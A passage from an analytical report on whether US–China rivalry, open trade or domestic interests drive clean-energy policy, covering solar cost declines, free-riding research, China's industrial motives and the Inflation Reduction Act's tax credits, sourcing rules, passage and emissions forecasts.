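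They can also point to the dates. Germany passed its feed-in tariff before China's solar industry was a competitive threat, and the Greens who pushed for it cared about pollution, climate change and ending nuclear power. Suntech and its competitors grew large before Beijing backed them and before Steven Chu spoke of a Sputnik moment. So rivalry between the United States and China cannot have started the fall in prices. But prices kept falling through the 2010s, when Beijing was backing the industry and Washington was taxing its exports. Michael Davidson, an engineer and policy scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Goldkorn, in *Can China clean up its energy act*, that "relatively unfettered trade" had helped cut the cost of clean technologies by 90%, although the United States and Europe had imposed several rounds of duties.

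This reply counts against the claim that the US–China race made solar power cheap. It does not rule out the hope of gaining an industry as a cause, because someone still had to want factories enough to pay for them.

Open trade also made it harder to sustain subsidies. Cheap Chinese panels and turbines bankrupted Western manufacturers, and politicians began to ask why their taxpayers should support Chinese industry. *The Global Green Economy* (Schmitz and Lema, 2015) starts from this complaint. A government that subsidises solar power for the sake of jobs may lose interest when those jobs are in another country.

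### Whether to put pressure on China

Other writers defend diplomacy. Geall and colleagues, who worked at China Dialogue, Chatham House and the think tank E3G, replied in 2021 to Erickson and Collins's plan for a carbon tariff coalition. They agreed that China had to burn less coal and that its latest five-year plan was too weak. But they thought confrontation would fail, as it had in Copenhagen in 2009, when Western governments assumed they could push China into a last-minute deal.

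Geall, Peters and Tsang also pointed out that Chinese officials disagree among themselves. In January 2021 the central environmental inspectors condemned the National Energy Administration for failing to bring the coal power sector into line with national guidelines. Geall, Peters and Tsang warned that a fight with China would cost the United States support in poorer countries. The United States and Europe had emitted almost half of all the carbon dioxide released since 1850, China 12% and India 3%, and rich countries were behind on the $100 billion a year they had promised. The three still saw a place for competition, and wanted the United States to start "a race to the top" in green technology.

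Erickson and Collins answered that Beijing would want something in return for its cooperation. They quoted Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who had said that April that Washington could not keep challenging China over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong and still expect help on issues it cared about. China was the only major industrial power whose emissions rose in 2020. *Honored to Join at Foreign Affairs* (Erickson, 2021) reprints a passage that accuses Beijing of wanting the United States and the European Union to act as "industrial crash-test dummies", cutting emissions first and bearing the cost.

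Both sides believed that some Chinese officials wanted faster change. Erickson and Collins thought foreign pressure would strengthen these "sidelined reformers", while the reply implied that it would weaken them. Neither side offered much evidence about the effect of pressure, though this question matters more to their dispute than whether Beijing is sincere.

Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington over Taiwan in 2022, but Chinese companies kept building solar and wind farms at record speed. The talks therefore cannot have done much to drive construction, which is evidence against the view that such diplomacy determines how fast China cuts emissions.

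Lewis has studied a more practical kind of cooperation. For *Cooperating for the Climate* (2023), she collected 434 clean-energy agreements between China and 43 other countries. In *How to Cooperate with China on Climate*, she told Wang that the best of her three main cases was the US–China Clean Energy Research Center, set up in 2009. Each country paid for its own side, and researchers from both chose the projects together. A British plan to build coal plants with carbon capture in China never went ahead, even after the European Union joined.

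In another case, Chinese researchers had a new biofuel process but no good place to test it at home, so they tested it in Brazil with Brazilian colleagues. They patented it and put it to use in both countries. Lewis describes the project in Georgetown University's *Diverse Approaches to Clean Energy Cooperation With China* (2023), which also says that the number of new US agreements fell to zero under the first Trump administration.

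Lewis's work is better evidence that rivals can do research together than that joint research cuts emissions. She followed up only three centres in depth, and measured patents, students trained and workshops held. She also found little cooperation on electric vehicles and batteries, where companies feared losing their technology. Lewis said "competition is good" for innovation, but worried that building separate supply chains would raise costs.

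### Doing without China

Davidson, Lewis, Nahm and two other scholars assessed the risks of relying on China for wind power, solar power, batteries, carbon capture and low-carbon steel in a 2022 article in *Science*. They considered dangers such as job losses, stolen technology and interrupted supplies, and rated most of the risks low to medium, according to The Diplomat. Armies, for instance, need different batteries from the ones the world needs in bulk to slow climate change. UC San Diego's *Decoupling from China on Clean Tech Comes with Far More Risks* reports that solar panels and batteries carried a higher risk of interrupted supply, because so much of the manufacturing is in China. The article recommended buying these from more countries, without trying to make everything at home.

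The ratings rest partly on the scholars' own judgement. The supply risk also looks larger now than it did in 2022. China restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and announced worldwide controls on rare earths in October 2025. Scott Moore told the Hoover Institution that the rare earth controls were "a bit of an own goal", since they prompted other countries to look for new suppliers.

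In *Can the U.S. and China Ease Tensions with a Clean Tech Détente?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Busby, Goldman and Villalobos (2024) accept that depending on China is a security problem. They calculated what would happen if China made clean-energy equipment only for itself. They assumed that, on a path to net-zero emissions, the rest of the world would need 81.5% of global production in 2035, equal to its expected share of the world economy. The table gives their figures as multiples of 2023 manufacturing capacity.

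| | Growth needed worldwide by 2035, with trade | Growth needed outside China by 2035, without trade |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 1.1 times | 4.7 times |
| Wind | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
| Heat pumps | 3.9 times | 5.3 times |
| Batteries | 3.8 times | 21 times |
| Electrolysers (for making hydrogen) | 17 times | 45 times |

Busby and colleagues think the rest of the world is unlikely to manage this. They are probably right about batteries, since capacity outside China would have to grow by about 29% a year for 12 years. Solar and wind capacity outside China would have to grow by about 14% a year, which is hard but not obviously impossible. Few governments propose to cut off all trade, so the table gives an upper limit.

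Their proposed détente has four parts. The United States would welcome joint ventures and licensing deals with Chinese battery and car makers, so that American firms could learn from them as Chinese firms once learned from Western ones. The two governments would make mineral markets more transparent, and China would rein in its excess capacity. Washington would stop treating Chinese clean-energy exports to developing countries as a threat. Both governments would refrain from new trade restrictions. The proposal had a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration negotiated limits on Japanese car exports and Japanese companies built factories in America. But Japan was an ally, and Ford, under political pressure, had already scaled back a Michigan battery plant using Chinese technology.

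### What should happen when borders close

If open exchange made clean energy cheap, closing borders is likely to raise its price and reduce how much of it countries install. The Quincy Institute's *Why we can’t solve the climate crisis without China* (2020) said that decoupling would make the climate crisis "extremely difficult, if not impossible, to solve". Most of the scholars expect a milder effect. Karplus (2025), in *Sustaining the Global Energy Transition*, lists protectionism, high interest rates and concentrated supply chains as threats that could slow clean technology. *The Cost of Going Solo in Solar* (2022), by a researcher who co-wrote a study of how much global supply chains have saved solar buyers, predicts that removing US tariffs would speed up installation.

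A split with China over a technology that China mostly makes would probably raise costs far more for everyone else than for China. Suppose a new technology has a learning rate of 20%, and the world splits into two blocs that share no knowledge or equipment. If each bloc does half the production, each is one doubling behind where an undivided world would be, so its costs are 25% higher (1 ÷ 0.8). If one bloc does only an eighth, it is three doublings behind and its costs are 95% higher, while the larger bloc's costs are only about 4% higher.

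The damage is smaller for a mature technology, because both blocs keep what they learned before the split. If total world production would have quadrupled after the split, a bloc that does half of the new production ends up with costs about 16% higher, compared with 25% for the new technology. In the podcast, Nemet was not very worried about solar power and thought that more factories outside China might even help, but he feared that restrictions on people and knowledge would hold back technologies at an earlier stage.

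One early trade dispute gives the view only partial support. Davidson told Goldkorn that China responded to US duties on its panels by taxing American polysilicon, the purified silicon used in them, and then building up its own industry in Xinjiang, where there are serious human rights concerns. The Diplomat reports that the US share of world capacity fell from 24% to 1 or 2%, while China's reached 95% by 2024. American producers suffered, as the view predicts, but the world price of panels kept falling.

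Defenders of trade should therefore expect the harm to appear first in the protected market, as higher prices and fewer installations than in similar countries that stayed open to trade. Supporters of rivalry would expect new domestic factories to make up for this harm within a few years. Closed borders might even help other countries for a time. Karplus observes that US and European tariffs on Chinese electric cars have shifted competition for buyers to Asia, Latin America and Africa, where more electric cars would cut emissions if the electricity was clean.

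## The view that domestic interests matter more than either description

Some scholars think a government's climate policy depends mostly on who gains and who loses at home, whereas supporters of rivalry and defenders of open trade both assume it depends a good deal on what other countries do. A coal company and a wind turbine maker want different things from their government whether or not China leads in solar power, and these scholars think policy follows whichever side has more influence.

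### The dispute over free riding

The best-known case for this view is *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018, published in a journal in 2020), by the political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger. The title refers to the prisoner's dilemma, the economists' name for games like the one in which both countries wait. Aklin and Mildenberger examined quantitative data, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found that the evidence for free riding was weak for such an influential theory.

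Aklin and Mildenberger reasoned that if free riding drove climate policy, governments would act when others acted and hold back when others held back, and would do very little until a treaty limited free riding. They looked for both patterns and found neither.

Several episodes fit this view. Finland, Norway and Sweden began taxing carbon in 1990 and 1991, before the first UN climate treaty. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, yet the European Union, Japan and Canada ratified it the following year. No other country followed the United States when it announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement. The Senate's vote against exempting developing countries looks more like fear of free riding. But senators from coal and oil states had reason to oppose emission limits whatever China did, and China's exemption gave them an argument that was easier to defend in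 public.

In *Comment*, a reply in the same journal, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) objected that standard models of collective action predict neither pattern. If they are right, the absence of these patterns is not evidence against free riding.

A small change to the two-country game shows why. Suppose a country can cut emissions in steps, and each step costs more than the last: 5, then 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65. Every step brings a benefit of 30 to each country. A country thinking only of itself takes three steps, because the fourth would cost it 35 and bring it only 30. The two countries together gain 60 from each step, so they would be best off if each took six. A free rider therefore takes three steps even without a treaty, whether the other country takes six or none. In *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, Chen and Zeckhauser expect "significant under-provision" of such shared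 benefits, meaning some action but too little.

Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the theory, but their defence makes it harder to test. Governments have cut emissions by less than would be best for the world, as the theory predicts, but the same would have happened if coal companies had blocked stricter laws. In *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023), Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their position.

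A later paper, *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, looks more directly at how countries respond to one another. It divides the emission cuts pledged by other countries by those pledged by the United States. The ratio is between 2.5 and 10.8, and the paper suggests that American policy may prompt pledges elsewhere. However, other countries together emit more than five times as much as the United States, so the ratio could fall in that range even if each country made its pledge for its own reasons.

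Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries to test how the public reacts to pledges. Only unconditional pledges raised support abroad. Offers to cut emissions if others did so too had no such effect, although they should reassure people who worry about free riding. The result is also a problem for a purely domestic account, because it means foreign pledges can change opinion.

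Both explanations may be partly right. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, describes how fossil fuel producers lobby against climate policy and so help create the global collective-action problem. If so, a treaty that dealt with free riding could still fail in any country where those producers were strong enough to block it.

### How subsidies are meant to create their own supporters

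If domestic opposition is the main obstacle, a government needs domestic allies. Jonas Meckling, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued with colleagues in the journal *Science* in 2015 that governments can create them with green industrial policy. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* quotes their explanation that carbon taxes so often fail because they impose costs on "the powerful few" and bring scattered benefits to "the weak many". Suppose a tax costs ten companies $100 million each and benefits 100 million people by $20 each. The benefits are twice the costs, but each company has reason to spend millions fighting the tax, while few people will go to a meeting to defend a $20 benefit.

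A subsidy reverses the imbalance. A government might start with a feed-in tariff, spreading the cost so thinly over electricity bills that few people object. Companies then build factories and wind farms, and their owners, workers and suppliers come to depend on the policy and lobby to keep it. As production grows and costs fall, other companies find it cheaper to cut emissions and have less reason to resist. The government can then pass a carbon tax that would have failed at the start, a sequence Meckling and his colleagues summed up as "Carrots buy sticks".

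A study reported in Hulac (2015), *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*, found that 54 countries, states and regions had put a price on carbon by 2013, and that about two-thirds of them had first introduced a feed-in tariff or required utilities to buy renewable power. Nina Kelsey, one of the study's authors, contrasted California, Denmark and Germany, which had strong renewable energy policies, with Australia and the US Congress, where plans for carbon trading failed. But the order of events is weak evidence that subsidies make a carbon price possible, because subsidies are easier to pass than taxes and governments would tend to introduce them first anyway.

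American climate advocates moved in the same direction. According to the Roosevelt Institute (2025), they largely gave up on carbon pricing after the failure of 2009 and turned to industrial policy. Public opinion gave them a reason to. *Public Opinion Foundations of the Clean Energy Transition* (Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley, 2023) cites an experiment in four rich countries in which raising the cost of a climate agreement from 1% to 2% of GDP reduced support by 20 percentage points. But it also cites a survey in which 71% of Americans were unsure the government would keep its promises to invest in their communities, and people may not defend a benefit they do not expect to last.

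*Renewable Energy for Climate Policy?* (2025), by the Danish political scientist Karl Magnus Møller, is the most thorough test of the theory, and it found little sign of the final step. Møller compared up to 147 countries between 1990 and 2019, accounting for wealth, the quality of public administration and dependence on fossil fuel income. A country with about 2.7 times as many renewable energy patents per person as another had about 1.2 times the odds of adopting a carbon price in a given year, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. Before he accounted for those factors, the figure was roughly 2.5. Rich, well-run countries tend to have both clean industries and carbon prices, so the two can occur together without one causing the other.

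Møller illustrates the point with Scandinavia. Renewable energy equipment makes up about 4% of Denmark's exports, 1.4% of Sweden's and 0.6% of Norway's. Yet the three countries score almost the same on a ten-point scale of how strictly they restrict fossil fuels, and Denmark scores lowest.

Møller's other studies help to explain why. Clean-energy companies in the European Union lobbied mainly for subsidies, and their opponents vastly outnumbered them on broader climate laws. Danes who lived near large wind-industry sites were no more likely than others to vote for parties that favoured climate action. He also found no electoral reward from new clean-energy investment in the United States. He does not rule out an effect, but thinks politicians would have to mobilise these industries deliberately.

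*Does industry drive politics?*, a press release from the German research institute RIFS, seems to contradict Møller. It describes a study by Laima Eicke and Silvia Weko, who found that countries with clean-energy industries became more ambitious about renewable energy policy in the following years. But Møller accepts that clean industries help to win more support for themselves, and doubts only that they get governments to restrict coal and oil.

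Meckling's later research also gives clean-energy firms a smaller role. For *Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, Trachtman, Inal and Meckling interviewed 32 people about climate laws in Colorado, Illinois and New York. They found that environmental groups did more than clean-energy companies to get the laws passed, and that dividing the opposition was also essential. In Illinois, labour unions wanted subsidies to keep nuclear plants open, while a bribery scandal had weakened the largest electric utility. Lawmakers left emissions from buildings out of the bill, partly to avoid a fight with the gas utilities.

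Opponents of climate policy can also change sides when they stand to receive public money. *The Decarbonization Bargain* describes carbon-intensive industries that could run on clean energy and have joined green groups in demanding public spending. Their support makes subsidies easier to pass, but an industry that supports subsidies for cleaner factories may still oppose a tax on its old ones.

### Why China built so much clean energy

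Chinese companies cannot campaign against their government as American ones can, and Møller left China out because its political system made lobbying and voting too hard to study. But official documents record the government's aims, most of which have little to do with the United States.

Energy security was an early concern for China, which became a net importer of oil in 1993 and was buying about 70% of its oil abroad by the late 2010s. In 2001 it started a national research programme on electric vehicles, which could run on power from domestic coal. The opening article of its 2005 Renewable Energy Law lists energy supply, energy security, environmental protection and economic development as the law's purposes, and mentions neither climate change nor a foreign rival.

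Air pollution became urgent in January 2013, when thick smog covered Beijing. That September the State Council ordered the region around the capital to cut fine-particle pollution by 25% by 2017 and set a national target of getting coal below 65% of energy use. Solar panels and electric cars helped with a problem that city residents could see.

Chinese officials also wanted economic growth. The State Council's 2012 plan for new energy vehicles described them as a way to ease pressure on energy supplies and the environment, and as a new source of growth. In 2014 Xi said developing them was the only way for China to become a strong car-making nation. China had struggled to match foreign companies at making petrol engines, and electric cars gave it another chance to compete. By 2023 clean industries accounted for 40% of China's economic growth, according to an estimate that Møller cites.

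Local governments competed for this growth. Officials' careers depend partly on how well their local economies do, so provinces and cities offered manufacturers cheap land, loans and guaranteed customers. By the end of 2017 Shenzhen, home of the car maker BYD, had replaced its entire fleet of about 16,000 buses with electric ones, and BYD built most of them. In 2020 the city of Hefei led an investment of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, in the struggling electric-car company NIO, which agreed to base its Chinese operations there. By July 2025 Xi was questioning whether every province needed to develop artificial intelligence, computing power and new energy vehicles.

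Chinese provinces compete with one another for industry much as countries do, so the incentive to build clean energy industries can be strong even without a foreign rival.

The documents are also consistent with some foreign rivalry. The 2012 plan referred to gaining an international competitive advantage, and Made in China 2025 aimed to replace foreign suppliers. Chinese leaders put more weight on technological self-reliance after the United States began restricting sales to Chinese technology companies in the late 2010s, and this may have increased their support for clean industries. But the main programmes began years earlier, and much of the competition was with German, Japanese and South Korean companies.

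Domestic interests also help explain why China kept building coal plants. Beijing let provincial governments approve these plants from late 2014. Approvals surged the next year because power stations, like battery factories, brought investment and jobs. China introduced a national carbon market in 2021, after years of subsidies, which is the order Meckling and his colleagues would expect. But the market had no fixed cap on total emissions, and power companies received most of their permits free. China's clean industries had grown very large, but their growth had not yet led to strict limits on coal.

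### What the domestic view predicts

If this view is right, the rivalry frame is mostly a label that politicians choose to suit their audience. Obama used it when he recommended clean energy to people who doubted climate science. The policies would have been much the same under another name. Denmark, for example, built up its wind industry before American politicians talked of a race with China. The view also implies that climate laws survive where they have powerful beneficiaries, whatever politicians said when they passed them. The repeal of many US clean-energy tax credits in 2025 is a test of that prediction.

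Any such test has to measure the beneficiaries' power in advance, by their jobs, investment or spending on lobbying. Otherwise researchers could infer that power from whether a law survived, and no result could count against the theory.

It would count against this view if governments raised subsidies soon after a rival did, with no change in the balance of interests at home, or if they gave large subsidies to an industry with hardly any domestic firms to ask for them. The evidence would be especially strong if countries that regard China as a strategic rival supported clean industry more than countries with similar economies that do not. Meckling (2025) reports that policymakers most often give strategic competitiveness and climate protection as their goals for green industrial policy. That is some evidence for rivalry, but policymakers would likely state the same goals even if rivalry were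 only a label.

Rivalry may also create the interests that later keep a policy in place. Allan, Lewis and Oatley (2021), in *Green Industrial Policy and the Global Transformation of Climate Politics*, argue that green industrial policy has brought "purpose and competition" to environmental politics, as governments try to win places for their companies in global supply chains. A government worried about China might pay for a battery factory, whose owners and workers then defend the subsidy for their own reasons. The subsidy's survival would show that domestic interests were strong, but not whether the factory would have been built without the rivalry.

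## The Inflation Reduction Act as climate law and as competition policy

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 paid companies and households to cut emissions, but in several cases they had to use American factories or avoid Chinese ones to get the full amount, or to get anything. Most of the money came as tax credits, which reduce a tax bill dollar for dollar. Congress set no limit on total spending for the main credits, so their total cost depended on how much people built and bought.

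### Clean electricity

The credits for clean electricity came closest to pure climate policy. As Congress enacted them in *117th Congress Public Law 169*, any power plant that opened after 2024 could qualify if its net greenhouse gas emissions were zero or less, whatever technology it used. Owners chose between two credits. Section 45Y of the tax code gave them about $27.50 for each megawatt-hour the plant produced in its first ten years, and section 48E gave them 30% of the cost of building the plant. Large batteries that store power for the grid also qualified for 48E.

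Except for very small plants, projects got these rates only if they paid the prevailing local wage and employed apprentices. Otherwise, they got a fifth as much. These requirements had nothing to do with emissions or China, but people who explain climate policy by domestic interests would expect them.

Congress set both credits to start phasing out after 2032 or after emissions from American power plants had fallen to a quarter of their 2022 level, whichever came later.

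The law addressed competition with China through its domestic-content bonus. To get the bonus, a developer had to use American steel and iron, and American products had to make up a minimum share of the cost of the manufactured equipment. For most projects, the share was 40% if construction began before 2025, rising in steps to 55% if it began after 2026. The bonus raised the 45Y credit by a tenth and the 48E credit from 30% to 40% of the project's cost.

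Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million with imported equipment. After the 30% credit, the developer pays $70 million. The bonus for using American equipment raises the credit to 40%, so the developer could spend up to $116.7 million on an American-equipped farm and still pay only $70 million. At that price, the government would pay $46.7 million instead of $30 million for the same amount of clean electricity. The extra $16.7 million supports American manufacturers, and it helps the climate only if their factories eventually make solar power cheaper or more plentiful. But the bonus was optional, so a developer could buy Chinese panels, pay any import duties and still collect the basic credit.

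### Factory output

The 45X credit paid manufacturers for each solar, wind or battery component they made in the United States and sold. The credit was 7 cents per watt for a finished solar panel and another 4 cents per watt for the cells inside it. Companies that refined certain minerals got back 10% of their production costs.

A manufacturer claiming the 45X credit did not have to show that its product would reduce emissions. It could run the factory on coal power and export everything it made. For most products, the credit would shrink from 2030 and disappear after 2032, regardless of the country's emissions. In the two-country game, 45Y and 48E lower the cost of cutting emissions, while 45X pays for a share of the industrial prize.

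A common battery pack for an electric car stores 75 kilowatt-hours. For a pack that size, the credit was $2,625 for the cells, at $35 per kilowatt-hour, and $750 for assembling them into modules, at $10 per kilowatt-hour. A company that did both in the United States received $3,375, nearly a third of the pack's likely price, since packs sold for an average of about $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2023.

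The original 45X credit depended on where the factory was, regardless of who owned it, so a Chinese company could open a plant in Texas and claim the credit. Congress added limits on Chinese ownership and materials only in 2025, according to the *Clean Investment Monitor* (2025), a record of spending that the research firm Rhodium Group keeps with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

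### Electric cars

The 30D credit gave households up to $7,500 towards a new electric car or plug-in hybrid. The United States had offered a credit of that size for more than a decade, but phased it out for each manufacturer that sold 200,000 cars. The new law dropped that limit but capped buyers' income at $150,000 for single people and $300,000 for couples. It also capped the price of the car at $55,000, or $80,000 for a van, pickup or sport utility vehicle.

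The car also had to go through final assembly in North America. Half of the credit, $3,750, required that a minimum share of the battery's critical minerals, by value, be mined or processed in the United States or a country with which it had a free trade agreement, or recycled in North America. The other half depended on how much of the value of the battery's components came from North American factories.

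| Year the buyer received the car | Minimum share of minerals | Minimum share of components |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from April) | 40% | 50% |
| 2024 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 60% | 60% |
| 2026 | 70% | 70% |
| 2027 | 80% | 80% |
| 2028 | 80% | 90% |
| 2029 onwards | 80% | 100% |

The foreign-entity rules, which deny tax credits to products or firms with specified ties to China and a few other states, were stricter. From 2024 a car lost the whole credit if a "foreign entity of concern" had made any of its battery components, and from 2025 if such an entity had extracted, processed or recycled any of the critical minerals in the battery. The term covered companies that the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea owned, controlled or had jurisdiction over, so it included a South Korean company's factory in China.

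Suppose a manufacturer in Tennessee puts the 75-kilowatt-hour pack into a car that passes the mineral test. North American factories supply 95% of the battery's components by value. The other 5% is the separator, a thin film that keeps the electrodes in each cell apart, and it is made in China. A buyer who took delivery in December 2023 could claim $7,500, but one who took delivery of an identical car in January 2024 could claim nothing, although it would save just as much petrol. The battery maker would still get its $3,375 under 45X, which had no such rule.

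In this case the law's two aims conflict directly. Defenders of the sourcing rules could answer that a subsidy for cars with Chinese batteries would never produce an American battery industry. The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of labour unions and environmental groups, promoted the credit as a way to make cars cheaper and build a "complete and resilient supply chain" in North America (*Summary of Key Policy Provisions*). Rhodium Group agrees that the rules created strong demand for American-made batteries. Their effect on the climate depends on whether the new factories added to the world's supply of batteries or mostly replaced batteries that would have come from Asia. In the second case, the rules raised the price of some electric cars without cutting emissions.

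### The leasing route

The law offered a way around these restrictions through a separate credit, 45W, for businesses that bought clean vehicles "for use or lease". The credit was worth up to $7,500 for a car and $40,000 for a heavy truck, but could not exceed the vehicle's extra cost over a comparable petrol or diesel one. It had no assembly, mineral or component requirements, no foreign-entity rule, and no limits on the vehicle's price or the driver's income.

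In December 2022 the Treasury confirmed that a leasing company could claim the 45W tax credit for a car it leased to a household. A car with a Chinese battery separator could therefore still qualify for up to $7,500, and so could one built in South Korea or Germany. The money went to the leasing company, which could pass it on through lower monthly payments but did not have to.

Leasing grew from a small share of new electric cars in 2022 to more than a third in 2024. That share overstates how many cars avoided the sourcing rules, because some leased cars would have met them and some drivers leased for other reasons, such as worry about resale value. Still, anyone willing to lease could largely avoid the strictest rules in the law. This was probably good for emissions in the short run, and it pleased allies who had complained about the assembly rule. It also weakened the incentive to build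 batteries in America. Joe Manchin, the West Virginia Democrat whose vote had been essential to passing the law, protested that the Treasury was helping companies find loopholes.

### Who voted for it

The House of Representatives passed an earlier and much larger version of the bill in November 2021 by 220 votes to 213, according to the encyclopedia entry *Inflation Reduction Act*. Manchin announced a month later that he would not support it. Democrats held 50 of the 100 seats in the Senate and were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, so they needed all 50 of their votes. After Manchin agreed to a smaller bill, the Senate passed it on 7 August 2022 by 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. The House passed it on 12 August by 220 to 207. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

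Erickson and Collins hoped in 2021 that competition with China would make climate policy appeal to both parties. That did not happen with the Inflation Reduction Act, though it did with support for the semiconductor industry. On 27 July 2022, the day Manchin announced his deal, the Senate voted 64 to 33 for a bill that included about $52 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing. Its supporters presented it as a response to China, and seventeen Republicans voted for it.

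The comparison is imperfect, because the Inflation Reduction Act also raised taxes on large corporations and let the government negotiate some drug prices, and Republicans opposed both. A separate bill to subsidise battery factories might have won some of their votes. Gazmararian and colleagues cite survey experiments in which combining climate policy with social programmes raised support among Democrats but not Republicans. They think the law succeeded partly because it offered visible benefits, whereas earlier bills had put a price on carbon.

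Manchin's reasons matter more than most because the bill could not pass without him. His statement, printed in full in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Manchin Supports Inflation Reduction Act Of 2022* (2022), begins with inflation and the national debt, then turns to taxes and energy. He stressed that the bill "does not arbitrarily shut off our abundant fossil fuels" and said he would not vote for anything that made the country more dependent on foreign energy and supply chains. He mentioned China by name once, complaining that the Biden administration was "relying on Chinese President Xi" for critical minerals. He also spoke of a "new Cold War" and warned against Europe's model of energy. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier and was cutting gas supplies to Europe, so China was not the only rival he had in mind.

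Manchin's public reasons for backing the Inflation Reduction Act may not have been his real ones. He represented a coal state that Donald Trump had won by almost 40 percentage points, and he had to explain to its voters why he was supporting a Democratic climate bill. E&E News' *Manchin* (2022) quotes him calling it "an American bill" rather than a Democratic or Republican one.

Changes to the bill are better evidence of what rivalry achieved. The 2021 House version offered up to $12,500 for an electric car, including $4,500 extra if union members had assembled it in the United States. The final law dropped the union bonus and added the mineral, battery and foreign-entity rules. Manchin had objected to the bonus, and in the spring of 2022 he called new electric-car subsidies "ludicrous" and worried about depending on foreign batteries. Without the sourcing rules, he might not have accepted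 an electric-car credit at all. The large wind and solar credits, however, had been in the House bill from the start. Rivalry seems to have influenced who could claim the money more than whether the law passed. The sourcing rules were only one of the things Manchin asked for. He also obtained deficit reduction, more leasing of federal land and waters for oil and gas, and a promise of faster permits for pipelines and power lines.

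The White House did not present the law mainly as a move against China either. When Biden signed it on 16 August, he called it the biggest step forward on climate ever, and spent much of the speech on drug prices and corporate taxes. Supporters of the bill often spoke more broadly of energy security. One endorsement published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee described it as "a $369.75 billion investment in energy security and climate change programs". A senator could support energy security out of concern about China, Russia, petrol prices or the coal industry.

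### The emissions forecasts

When Manchin and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced their agreement, they said the bill would cut American emissions to roughly 40% below 2005 levels by 2030. Most of that reduction would have happened without the bill. *Emissions and energy impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2023) compared nine computer models, each run with and without the law. Six covered the whole American energy system and three covered only the power sector. The table gives their average forecasts.

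| | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions in 2030, compared with 2005 | −28% | −37% |
| Power-sector emissions in 2030, compared with 2005 | −51% | −68% |
| Wind and solar capacity added per year, 2021 to 2035 | 27 GW | 58 GW |
| Electric share of new car sales in 2030 | 31% | 41% |

The law accounted for about 9 percentage points of the projected cut in 2030 emissions from their 2005 level. That is roughly half a billion tonnes a year, or about 1% of the world total. None of the models showed the United States reaching its 2030 target, a cut of at least 50%. The law's effect grew with time, and by 2035 the models projected emissions 43% to 48% below their 2005 level, compared with 27% to 35% without the law.

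Bistline and colleagues warned that these were not predictions. The models could only roughly represent delays in getting permits, building power lines and expanding supply chains, and their results varied widely. Projections of new wind and solar capacity with the law ranged from 10 to 99 GW a year. In the models that covered the whole economy, spending on the credits ranged from $330 billion to $870 billion by 2030. The average, $510 billion, was well above what Congress's budget analysts had first expected.

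On average across the models, 64% of the emissions reduction in 2030 came from electricity, where the law let developers buy equipment from anywhere. Electric cars, the only products subject to the original foreign-entity rules, accounted for much less. Most of the expected climate benefit came from the part of the law with the fewest conditions aimed at China. But the forecasts left out most of the benefits a supporter of rivalry would credit to the law. Bistline and colleagues suggested that the law might make clean technology cheaper and so encourage other countries to adopt it, but they did not estimate the size of this effect.

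### Where the money went

By the middle of 2025, companies had spent $351 billion in three years on new factories, power plants and cleaner industrial sites, and had opened 2,586 facilities, according to Rhodium Group. Most of this spending was in places represented in Congress by Republicans. Bermel, Chan and colleagues (2025) matched projects from an earlier edition of Rhodium's record to congressional districts. E2 (2025), a business group that lobbies for clean energy, counted only projects announced after the law passed, most of them factories.

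| | Republican districts | Democratic districts |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent, July 2022 to December 2024 (Bermel and colleagues) | $223 billion | $66 billion |
| Money still to be spent on announced projects, end of 2024 (Bermel and colleagues) | $402 billion | $122 billion |
| New projects announced, August 2022 to June 2025 (E2) | $107.7 billion | $22.5 billion |

Republican districts received 77% of the money spent, although Republicans won 51% of House seats in 2024. *The geography of clean energy investments in the U.S.* (2025), by the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, estimates that Republican districts gained about three jobs for each job gained in Democratic districts. The law did not explicitly favour Republican districts, but wind and solar farms need open land, and many manufacturers prefer the South, where land is cheap and unions are weak.

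These totals are an imperfect measure of the political support the law created. Factories accounted for only about $100 billion of the $289 billion companies had spent by the end of 2024, based on quarterly figures from Bermel and colleagues. Most of the rest went to solar farms, wind farms and grid batteries, which need few workers once running. E2 counted about 117,000 planned jobs in 326 manufacturing projects but fewer than 4,000 in 49 power and fuel projects.

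Some of the factories would have been built without the law. The district with the most spending, North Carolina's ninth, contains a Toyota battery plant worth nearly $14 billion. Toyota chose the site in December 2021, eight months before the law passed, though it greatly enlarged the project afterwards. But spending on clean-energy factories rose from about $3 billion in the third quarter of 2022 to $15 billion in the second quarter of 2024, and a fivefold increase is hard to explain without the law's tax credits. In the last quarter of 2024, 93% of this spending was on electric cars, their batteries, minerals and chargers. The sourcing rules had the most influence in that industry, where China had a long lead.

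The boom was weakening before Congress repealed many of the credits in July 2025. Companies announced 51% less new factory investment in 2024 than in 2023. In the second quarter of 2025, while Congress debated the repeal, spending on factories fell to $11 billion. Companies cancelled about $5 billion of planned factories that quarter and announced about $4 billion of new ones. It was the first quarter on record in which cancellations exceeded announcements.

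## Whether talk of competing with China wins public support for climate policy

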